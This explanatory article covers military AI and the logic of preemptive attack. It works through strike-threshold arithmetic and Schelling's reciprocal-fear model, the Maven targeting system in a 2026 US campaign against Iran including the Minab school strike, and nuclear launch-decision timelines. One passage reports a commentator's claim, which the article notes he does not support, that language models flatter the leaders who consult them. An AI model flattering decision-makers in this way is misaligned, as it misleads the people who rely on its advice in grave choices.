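# Military AI, preemptive attack and arms-race instability, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

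## What makes a state strike first?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does some of the armed forces' work that used to need human judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone video, ranking targets, steering a weapon towards one of them, or finding a way into an enemy's computer network. Governments want it mainly because it is fast and can handle more data than any staff could read. Some strategists fear that the same qualities will make governments quicker to attack one another in a crisis, or will push rivals into an arms race that leaves both less safe. The stakes are highest when chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are involved. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

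Whether AI has such effects depends on why states strike first. Much of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear forces and each worried about losing its own in a surprise attack by the other. The theory applies fairly easily to AI because it is about incentives more than particular machines.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

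A state makes a preemptive attack when it strikes first because it believes the other side is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack when no attack is imminent but it expects to be weaker later. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Air Force, gives an Israeli example of each. In June 1967 Israel began the Six-Day War by attacking Egypt, which it believed was about to attack. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel did not expect an imminent Iraqi attack, but it feared that Iraq would have nuclear weapons some years later.

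International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually forbids a preventive one, RAND notes. This gives governments a reason to blur the two terms. The 2002 US National Security Strategy did so by using "preemptive" for attacks on threats that might still be years away. The US Defense Department's own definition, quoted in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006), is much narrower. It requires "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack, which few leaders in a crisis have had.

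The two motives also involve different timescales. A government considering preemption is thinking about the next hours or days and what it believes its rival is doing now, while one considering prevention is forecasting how power will shift over years. Technology that shortens warning time affects the motive for preemption, and technology that promises one side a lasting lead affects the motive for prevention.

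### The preemption threshold

A state deciding whether to strike first in a crisis weighs the value of continued peace (P), of striking first (F) and of being struck first (R). In most crises, P is the highest of these values and R the lowest. Let q be the chance that the other side is going to attack.

A state that strikes gets F. A state that waits gets P if no attack comes and R if one does, so on average waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qR. Striking is the better choice when

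F > (1 − q)P + qR,

which rearranges to

q > (P − F) / (P − R).

The fraction on the right is the preemption threshold. A state that weighs only gains and losses will wait below this threshold and attack above it, even though it would have preferred peace.

Suppose a state values peace at 0, a war it starts at −40 and a war the enemy starts at −100. The threshold is then 40/100, so the state attacks if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%. The numbers are invented, but the threshold falls whenever starting a war becomes less harmful to the state or being attacked first becomes more harmful.

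| Situation | P | F | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| A first strike works better | 0 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| The side that waits suffers more | 0 | −40 | −160 | 25% |

In the lower two rows, only the weapons have changed. Neither side is more hostile, but a suspicion that a government could have tolerated before is now enough to start a war.

The formula assumes that a first strike is worth F whether or not the enemy was really about to attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, gives a more general rule without that assumption. It compares the loss from attacking when the enemy would have held back with the loss from holding back when the enemy attacks. In the starting case above, these losses are 40 and 60. Striking makes sense only if the odds of an enemy attack are higher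 than 40 to 60, which is the same 40% probability threshold that the formula gives.

RAND reaches much the same conclusion without algebra. In its account, the decision depends on two things, how certain the enemy attack is and how much better it is to strike first than to let the enemy do so. RAND treats Israel in 1967 as a relatively easy case, because striking first offered a large advantage and the threat seemed close to certain. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a hard one. War looked so much worse to the United States than the status quo that even slight doubt about whether an attack was inevitable favoured waiting. In other cases, striking first offers a large advantage but nobody knows whether the attack will ever come. RAND's examples are potential nuclear attack and terrorists who might acquire nuclear or very dangerous biological weapons.

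### Reciprocal fear

So far q has been a fixed number, but in a real crisis it depends on what the other side is thinking, and the other side is making the same calculation. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to, and so on. A small temptation on each side, too weak by itself to make either man shoot, looks as though it could grow into a reason to fire.

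Schelling found that mutual fear leads to war under some conditions but not others, although people often cite his work as proof that it spirals into war. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, misjudgement or accident, and then asked whether the players' fears would build on one another. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance rises to 80%, the other side expects −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. Its rival foresees this and attacks too.

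In that model, either the basic danger is big enough to make one side shoot, or both sides can see that it is not. The danger does not spiral gradually, because longer chains of "he thinks that I think" add nothing when both sides are rational and know the same facts.

The spiral returns once either condition fails. Fear can cause it, because if I am nervous I am more likely to shoot, and when you notice, you become nervous too, which frightens me more. An imperfect warning system can also cause it, even without emotion. An operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For the same spending on radar and staff, a rule that catches more real attacks also produces more false alarms. A government that grows more worried about surprise attack will sensibly accept less evidence before it "retaliates", which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then faces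 a greater danger and loosens its own rule. Depending on the numbers, the risk either settles at a higher level or keeps growing.

Even where it settles, both sides end up worse off than if they had kept their warning systems less sensitive. In the fully symmetrical version of the model, they would do best to agree to have no warning system at all. Such a deal is very hard to enforce because it depends on how much evidence each government will demand in a future emergency, which a rival cannot inspect. Schelling adds that better warning technology usually helps, but some improvements change the trade-off so that each side chooses to run more risk of false alarm. This seems to be the most useful part of the model for thinking about AI, because it means a more accurate sensor does not always make a crisis more stable.

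A state can also gain by visibly limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because a rival with less to fear is less likely to strike first. Schelling compares the two states to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

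Strategists use "crisis stability" to mean that neither side in a crisis would gain enough from striking first to do so. In the formula, this means that each side's threshold is high and its perceived chance of being attacked stays well below it.

For nuclear-armed states, crisis stability rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons, chiefly nuclear ones, rather than its cities, threaten that capability. If an enemy first strike would do a country 1,000 units of harm, but the country could limit the harm to 40 by disarming the enemy first, then striking first minimizes its expected harm whenever the probability of an enemy attack is above 4%. If enough enemy missiles would survive to inflict 900 units of harm in return, that threshold rises to 90%. Second-strike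 capability therefore reduces the incentive to strike first, because retaliation would make doing so almost as harmful as being struck first.

A state's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack depends on how many of its weapons survive and remain in contact with someone who can order their use. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, was an early challenge to the assumption that owning nuclear weapons guarantees this ability. Wohlstetter argued that Western journalists greatly overestimated how hard a Soviet surprise attack would be and vastly underestimated how hard it would be for the West to retaliate.

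Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for disarmament, because a low limit on both sides' missiles can make a first strike more tempting than a high limit would. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy can reduce them to 100 by firing 200. If it has 400, the enemy has to fire two at each, or 800 in all, to leave the same 100. Doubling the defender's force therefore quadruples the number of missiles the attacker must fire.

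The enemy sees 200 new missiles and cannot be sure what they are for. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another less secure and prompt it to respond. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more or faster in response to the other. It can conflict with crisis stability, as the missile example shows, so anyone who calls a technology "destabilising" needs to specify which of the two it would damage.

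The political scientist Robert Jervis tied these ideas to technology in an influential argument that when attacking becomes cheaper and more effective, states compete harder for security and wars become likelier. Many warnings about new weapons rest on this argument, but Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared it with the historical record and found the evidence mixed. One reason for caution is that a weapon can favor the attacker in two ways. It can make conquest easier whether a state attacks early or late, or it can reward the side that moves first. A weapon may do the first without the second, and only the second lowers the preemption threshold.

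### The rarity of preemptive war

Preemptive wars have been rare. This is a serious objection to the argument above, and the main historical one, because if the logic of preemption is so strong, there should have been many. In a 1995 study, the political scientist Dan Reiter searched past wars for those in which the attacker struck because it expected an imminent attack. He found only three, according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War. Crises in which both sides mobilised and feared the worst have been far more common.

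Fear of political damage helps explain why states hold back from striking first. A state that fires first usually looks like the aggressor, especially to countries that were less alarmed by the threat, and it can lose allies, aid and support at home. Israel faced this choice again in October 1973. RAND finds that it had considerable military reasons to strike Egypt first, but the political drawbacks outweighed them, and Israel was attacked first. The formula can include these drawbacks in F. If the military effects of a first strike are worth −20 and the loss of support subtracts another 40, F falls from −20 to −60 and the threshold rises from 20% to 60%.

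Preemption is also rare, the Carnegie Council argues, because governments can seldom tell whether a rival's preparations are offensive. Troops moving to a border may be about to invade, or bluffing, or afraid of invasion themselves. RAND similarly notes that satellites can count tanks, but learning a rival's intentions tends to depend on spies and intercepted messages. Moral reluctance may also hold leaders back. *Historical Trends on Preemption* treats it as probably the most important reason why the United States never used its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

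Lindley examined the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and classed between 19% and 33% of them as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. The share was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. He included wars that a state content with the existing order began against one that wanted to change it, which is a rough guide to motive. His databases do not record how imminent a threat was, so he cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. His finding is compatible with Reiter's if most of these wars were preventive. In that case, states have started many more wars because they feared a future threat than because they expected an imminent attack.

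Reiter's three cases are somewhat reassuring. They suggest that a modest first-strike advantage does not push governments into war the way the burglar story implies, and anyone who claims that AI will make preemption common has to explain why it would overcome restraints that have usually held. But none of the three wars began between two nuclear-armed states, and these are the states whose first strikes matter most here. Such states have also had few grave crises with each other, so the absence of a nuclear preemptive war is weaker evidence than it looks.

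A count of preemptive wars would also miss the harm that first-strike advantages can do without causing one. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a set of course notes, explains this through bargaining. War is costly, so there is normally a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. An advantage for the side that strikes first makes fighting more attractive to each of them and narrows the range. It rarely closes the range completely, so preemptive wars should be rare, but a narrower range makes it more likely that misjudgements or hard bargaining will lead to other kinds of war.

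### Three kinds of military AI

Military AI can be divided into analysis and decision support, autonomous weapons, and cyber tools. These systems have little in common, and they affect the threshold for striking first in different ways.

Analysis software sorts through images, intercepted signals and reports, while a decision-support system also recommends actions to a human who decides. These programs mostly affect q, the estimate of whether an attack is coming, and could improve it. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability suggests that machine learning may help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis and avoid misperception. It also warns that there have been so few nuclear crises that such a system would have hardly any real data to learn from, and that it may be unable to explain its conclusions. The same analysis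 can also change F if it helps one side find the other's mobile missiles.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the roundtable's worrying scenario, swarms of stealthy long-range autonomous craft work together with AI-driven surveillance and very fast munitions, and pose some risk even to the missile submarines and mobile launchers that states rely on for a second strike. That would increase the advantage of striking first over waiting.

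AI can speed up both finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computers and defending one's own. A cyberattack that cut a government off from its nuclear forces would weaken its ability to retaliate, without a shot being fired. Cyber operations are already part of ordinary warfare. The US government has acknowledged using them alongside its strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. Good cyber defence reduces the pressure to strike first, because leaders who trust their communications have less reason to hurry.

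Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, span these categories. They learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to summarise intelligence, draft military plans or write computer code on request.

The roundtable's contributors are generally pessimistic about the short to medium term. The best evidence they give against their own view is the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used new technology heavily and it has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons for Russia to destroy, so the war has not tested the case in which striking first would matter most.

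## How much has AI speeded up targeting in war?

The "kill chain" is military planners' term for the steps from spotting an object to striking it and checking the damage. If software shortens the chain enough, an attacker can hit more targets before the other side reacts, which increases both the advantage of striking first and the danger of waiting. American officials claim that AI has cut parts of the chain from days to seconds. That is probably true of some steps, but aircraft and missiles still take as long to arrive as they did before.

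### From detection to damage assessment

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The table draws on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, and on Probasco's account of the system's development in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

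| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a box round possible targets in satellite images and drone video | Check the labels |
| Identify and locate | Puts reports from many sensors on one map | Decide what the object is |
| Filter and prioritise | Helps to order possible targets into a list | Rule out unlawful or pointless targets |
| Match to a weapon | Proposes and ranks available aircraft and other weapons | Choose one |
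| Approve and strike | Carries the request up the chain of command and the order down | Approve the strike and launch it |
| Assess damage | Shows new images and stores the results | Judge whether the strike worked |

Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Much of the time saved comes from having everything in one place, and ordinary software could have done a good part of that. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Another Pentagon official recalls people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

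More is publicly known about how Maven ranks weapons than about how it ranks targets. When a user selects a target, Maven shows the aircraft and other weapons nearby, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that Maven was also generating and prioritising targets in Iran, but the criteria it used are unclear.

A language model lets users question all this in plain English. It can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude model, though the company has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Judging by CSIS's account, nobody has published the measurements behind either figure. One of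 the demonstrations it describes showed features that Palantir was still planning.

Speeding up one step also shortens the whole chain by less than such multiples suggest. Suppose a strike takes ten hours, six for analysis and approval and four to get an aircraft over the target. If software cuts the six hours to a minute, the strike still takes about four hours. Planning can be slow too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2026 that American planners worked to a decades-old 72-hour timeline for each day's air missions. CSET thought AI could shorten this, but much of the data it would need was in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit designed for itself.

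### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted measure of Maven's effect is that about 20 people can now do work that took more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery used the comparison in a speech (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS and CSET both take the figures from Probasco's study, which CSET published in August 2024.

Probasco writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 targeting cell. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. She gives no reference for the staff numbers, keeps her interviewees anonymous and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, accuracy or something else.

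The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. An exercise cannot show how 20 people would cope with a real enemy who hides, deceives and shoots back. The count also leaves out the people behind the software, which came from at least 21 companies. When soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, developers were on hand to improve it. Some of the gain that the comparison attributes to Maven also came from two decades of progress in satellites and communications.

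Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led Maven's development in the corps, has given a more modest figure. He said on a podcast that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to an *Economist* investigation relayed by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. Planning a whole operation is a different job from running a targeting cell, so both figures could be right. But both come from people close to the programme, and the hundredfold saving is based on an exercise, so it doesn't show how much Maven saves in war.

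Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to hit or dismiss. If all 20 people in a targeting cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The opening of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military statements collected by Defense One (2026). The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as O'Connor recounts in the *Newsweek* analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

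Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals in versions of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and in statements reported by Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026) and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). The daily averages below are calculated from these totals and are rough, because most of the totals are minimums.

| Day of the campaign | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
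|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 3 | 1,700+ | 350 | Phillips |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| 29 | 11,000+ | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 33 | 12,300+ | 325 | Kurdistan24 |
| 38 | 13,000+ | 140 | CENTCOM |

O'Connor puts the total number of targets at 13,000 after one month, but on 1 April Central Command counted 12,300 targets. Its figure of 13,000 was for combat flights.

The first-day figure of 1,000 targets is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up targeting. An attacker who chooses the date can prepare the opening list in advance, and the rate fell by more than half after the first day. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the assault as nearly "double the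 scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. "Scale" may mean something other than the number of targets, but the two claims are hard to reconcile if the lack of AI was the main limit on earlier campaigns.

Officials have confirmed less about AI's role than the press has reported. Cooper said in March that his forces were using advanced AI tools, that these cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The reports that Maven generated targets and that Claude worked inside it come from journalists and analysts. None of these accounts gives the number of targets AI found that people would have missed.

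The strikes used bombers, fighters, rocket launchers, cruise missiles and one-way attack drones. In the first 29 days, CENTCOM counted about 11,000 combat flights and 11,000 targets, or roughly one flight per target. However, missiles hit some targets without any aircraft, and some flights probably dropped no bombs.

Manson writes, in a book extract that Hvylya summarises, that Maven and its language models raised the number of targets the military could handle from 100 to 5,000 a day. If that is roughly right, the software could produce targets more than ten times faster than US forces hit them after the first day. In that case, aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets must have limited the pace of strikes. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

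### The Minab school strike

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials involved in it, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

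The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 it had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

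Several checks that might have caught the error were weak or missing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir says that finding flaws in the underlying data is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-checks old intelligence, and the function has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

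If the officials' account is right, AI contributed to the strike because people relied on it for a check that it was not making. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that software chose the school by itself. The original mistake was a human failure to update a record, and a slower process could have missed it too. But slower work gives people more chances to look at a recent photograph. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and before this attack Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

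The urgency came from the plan. Officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that the administration wanted an overwhelming assault and that planners were looking for strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. So the usual reason for striking first, to deny the enemy a chance to reply, left less time to check the targets, even though the attacker had chosen the day. A United Nations fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the mission's report as non-binding.

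### Earlier use in Somalia and Gaza

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased with the introduction of Maven's image recognition, which arrived at an American base there in December 2017. The investigation finds no evidence from Somalia that AI targeting makes strikes more accurate as well as faster, as its supporters often argue it will.

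That is a weak basis for blaming Maven. The number of strikes that used it, and which ones they were, remain classified, so the study can compare harm before and after Maven arrived but cannot compare strikes with and without it. President Trump had also reportedly loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, by dropping a requirement of near certainty that civilians would be safe, according to The Intercept (2020). Looser rules could produce the same rise. The numbers are also small and disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five. The finding that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm is much better supported than any claim that it caused more.

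Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor says that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it.

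The Washington Institute notes that Israel has for years used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. They cover much the same steps as Maven and also depend on the quality of their intelligence. Their use in Gaza is weaker evidence about first strikes between states, since Israel was fighting an armed group in a small territory that it already surrounded. More states may soon have such tools. NATO allies use Maven, and Central Command has reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen.

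### Speed and victory

Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his forces had achieved their military objectives in under 40 days, chiefly by reducing Iran's ability to project power, according to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, judged in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. These assessments partly concern different things, because a commander can destroy his assigned targets without the war achieving its political purpose.

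Later events have favoured the sceptics. O'Connor reports that by late November Khamenei's son led Iran, the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade, and Iranian forces were still striking American troops in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the strait. Even Cooper's narrower claim looks overstated if Iran can still carry out such attacks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that targeting systems produce targets but do not show whether hitting more of them will win the war.

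Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, goes further and suggests that language models are bad at strategy and prone to flatter the leaders who consult them. He offers no evidence that anyone used one to plan the war's strategy. The better-supported explanation is that faster targeting did roughly what its designers intended but was never enough to make Iran give in.

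Other governments could draw two opposite lessons about waiting, one of which is that it is more dangerous than they had thought. Iran let its enemies strike first and lost its supreme leader within a day. A state that fears the same fate may lower its preemption threshold, the probability of being attacked above which it would strike first. Suppose a weak state values peace at 0, a war it starts against a superpower at −90 and a war the superpower starts at −100. Its threshold is 90%, so it will almost always wait. If it comes to value being struck first at −160, the threshold falls to about 56%.

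But Iran was hit by more than 13,000 strikes and kept fighting. That suggests a large state with dispersed forces can survive an opening attack, and that an attacker should expect less from it. The first lesson is more likely to persuade a government whose most valuable weapons are few enough for an enemy to destroy on the first day.

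## Does machine speed leave leaders less time in a nuclear crisis?

A nuclear missile can fly between Russia and the United States in under 30 minutes. Both countries maintain the ability to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. If the warning were mistaken, the launch would be a nuclear first strike, so the time a leader has to check the warning and think matters. AI could probably give leaders a few more minutes. It may have a larger effect earlier, if it speeds up a conventional war so much that one side fears losing its nuclear weapons or its leaders.

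### The warning time budget

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. Blair had been a missile launch officer and became a prominent critic of launch on warning. The first two columns of the table follow his account, and the third is a judgement about what software could speed up.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could save |
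|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust | Seconds |
| 1–4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real | A minute or two |
| 4–9 | Staff alert the president and get advisers on the line | Little, since the delay is in reaching people |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, briefs the president | Little time, but the briefing could be better |
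| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 | Nothing |
| 17–20 | The president gives a decision and proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the order | Perhaps a minute |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and prepare the missiles | Up to two minutes, but only by removing the crews |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos in a set sequence | Nothing |
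| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | Nothing |

On this account the president has about seven minutes to think. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* gives a maximum of 12. That figure comes from a report by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons and that Blair co-founded, so the two estimates are not independent. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence site, provides outside support for one part of the timeline. It reports that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which matches Blair's gap between the president's decision and the first launch. Michael Hayden, a retired general, described the system as built for "speed and decisiveness", not for debate, according to NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016).

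A simple sum gives the president's share of the time:

D = T − B − A

Here T is the time until the first warheads land (27 minutes), B is the time up to the end of the briefing (10 minutes), and A is the time from the decision until the last land-based missile has left (10 minutes). That leaves 7 minutes for deliberation (D). AI can reduce B and A, but it can't change T, which depends on where the enemy missile is launched and how fast it flies.

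Suppose software took two minutes off both A and B. The president would then have 11 minutes, but the two savings would not be equally useful. American procedure requires confirmation from two independent sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). Radars can't detect the missiles until they have flown far enough, so briefing the president at minute 8 would give him two more minutes to think about a warning that only the satellites supported.

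If radar confirmation came at minute 15, he would have two minutes to decide, and only shortening A would give him longer. But A includes checks by the missile launch crews. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, which is a good reason to keep those checks.

Most nuclear decisions would be less rushed than this. Chambers and colleagues call a massive attack on American nuclear forces the most dangerous case but the least likely. They think a president would more likely face a nuclear strike in a regional war and have hours or a few days to respond. Even in a massive attack, the pressure to decide quickly would apply mainly to land-based missiles, because bombers can move given enough warning and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. That is why successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on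 launch on warning, though they have kept the option.

### The compression argument

The pessimistic argument is mostly about what happens before any missile warning. In this argument, AI speeds up each side's operations, and the slower side comes to fear losing its nuclear forces or its leaders before it can decide anything. So it raises its alert level, gives lower commanders authority to launch, or plans to launch earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives a version of this argument and the main objections to it.

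The claim about speed has the best support, at least for choosing targets and planning strikes. But in the Iran campaign, planning seems to have run well ahead of the strikes. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, whose job is to plan for the worst, warned in August 2026 that adversaries might use AI to speed up targeting and improve cyberattacks in ways that leave less time for decisions.

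A fast conventional defeat may not stop a state from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional wars that go badly, and a country could lose an army in a week while its missile submarines stayed safe. The fear of losing the ability to retaliate makes more sense where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, or where an enemy can easily find the leaders. The killing of Iran's supreme leader has probably increased the worry about leaders being found, although he had no nuclear weapons to command.

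A government that fears a disarming strike has alternatives to launching sooner. During the Cold War the United States built underground command posts, put a backup headquarters in the air and had an aide with the launch codes follow the president everywhere. It also adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979, because planners worried that an attack would leave it unable to retaliate. This fear pushed a secure superpower towards earlier launch, but also towards measures that made speed less necessary. Delegating launch authority is another option, but leaders are less likely to accept it because they generally want to decide for themselves whether a war turns nuclear.

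The argument that machine speed leaves leaders less time is therefore fairly weak for the United States, but much stronger for a state with few nuclear weapons, shared communications and leaders who are easy to find.

### Conventional AI and nuclear escalation

Pledges to keep AI out of the launch decision do not deal with this problem. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that AI can affect nuclear escalation even when it has no role in nuclear weapons systems. They focus on decision-support systems, which may hurry leaders or mislead them about an enemy's intentions, and on autonomy in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces.

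Conventional fighting can threaten nuclear forces because of entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces use the same equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An attacker might disable such a satellite or launcher to win a conventional battle, and the victim might see this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which an act escalates a conflict in a way the attacker did not intend or foresee.

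AI could make this more likely by finding such targets faster than commanders can consider what else they are used for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, thinks this is a greater danger than AI inside nuclear command and control. He describes leaders in a war between nuclear powers as playing a conventional game and a nuclear game at once. A command post may be an excellent target in the conventional game, but destroying it may convince the enemy that it has to use its nuclear weapons or lose them. Ford doubts that anyone knows how to train software to succeed at both games.

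The war in Ukraine is a partial test. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not done so, but it would see the same attacks very differently if they came from the United States.

The effect of time pressure also depends on a country's launch posture. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI. China or India would therefore take longer than Russia or the United States to launch in response to a fast but misleading analysis, unless a crisis had already led the government to put its warheads on missiles.

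### Faster analysis as a source of time

The same speed could help leaders if it were used for warning and advice. Recognizing a launch faster would give them longer to decide, which could prevent a hasty response to a false alarm. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, says he expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" for early warning, though he would still leave the decision to the president. Faster detection alone would probably save very little time, because satellites already detect a launch within about a minute.

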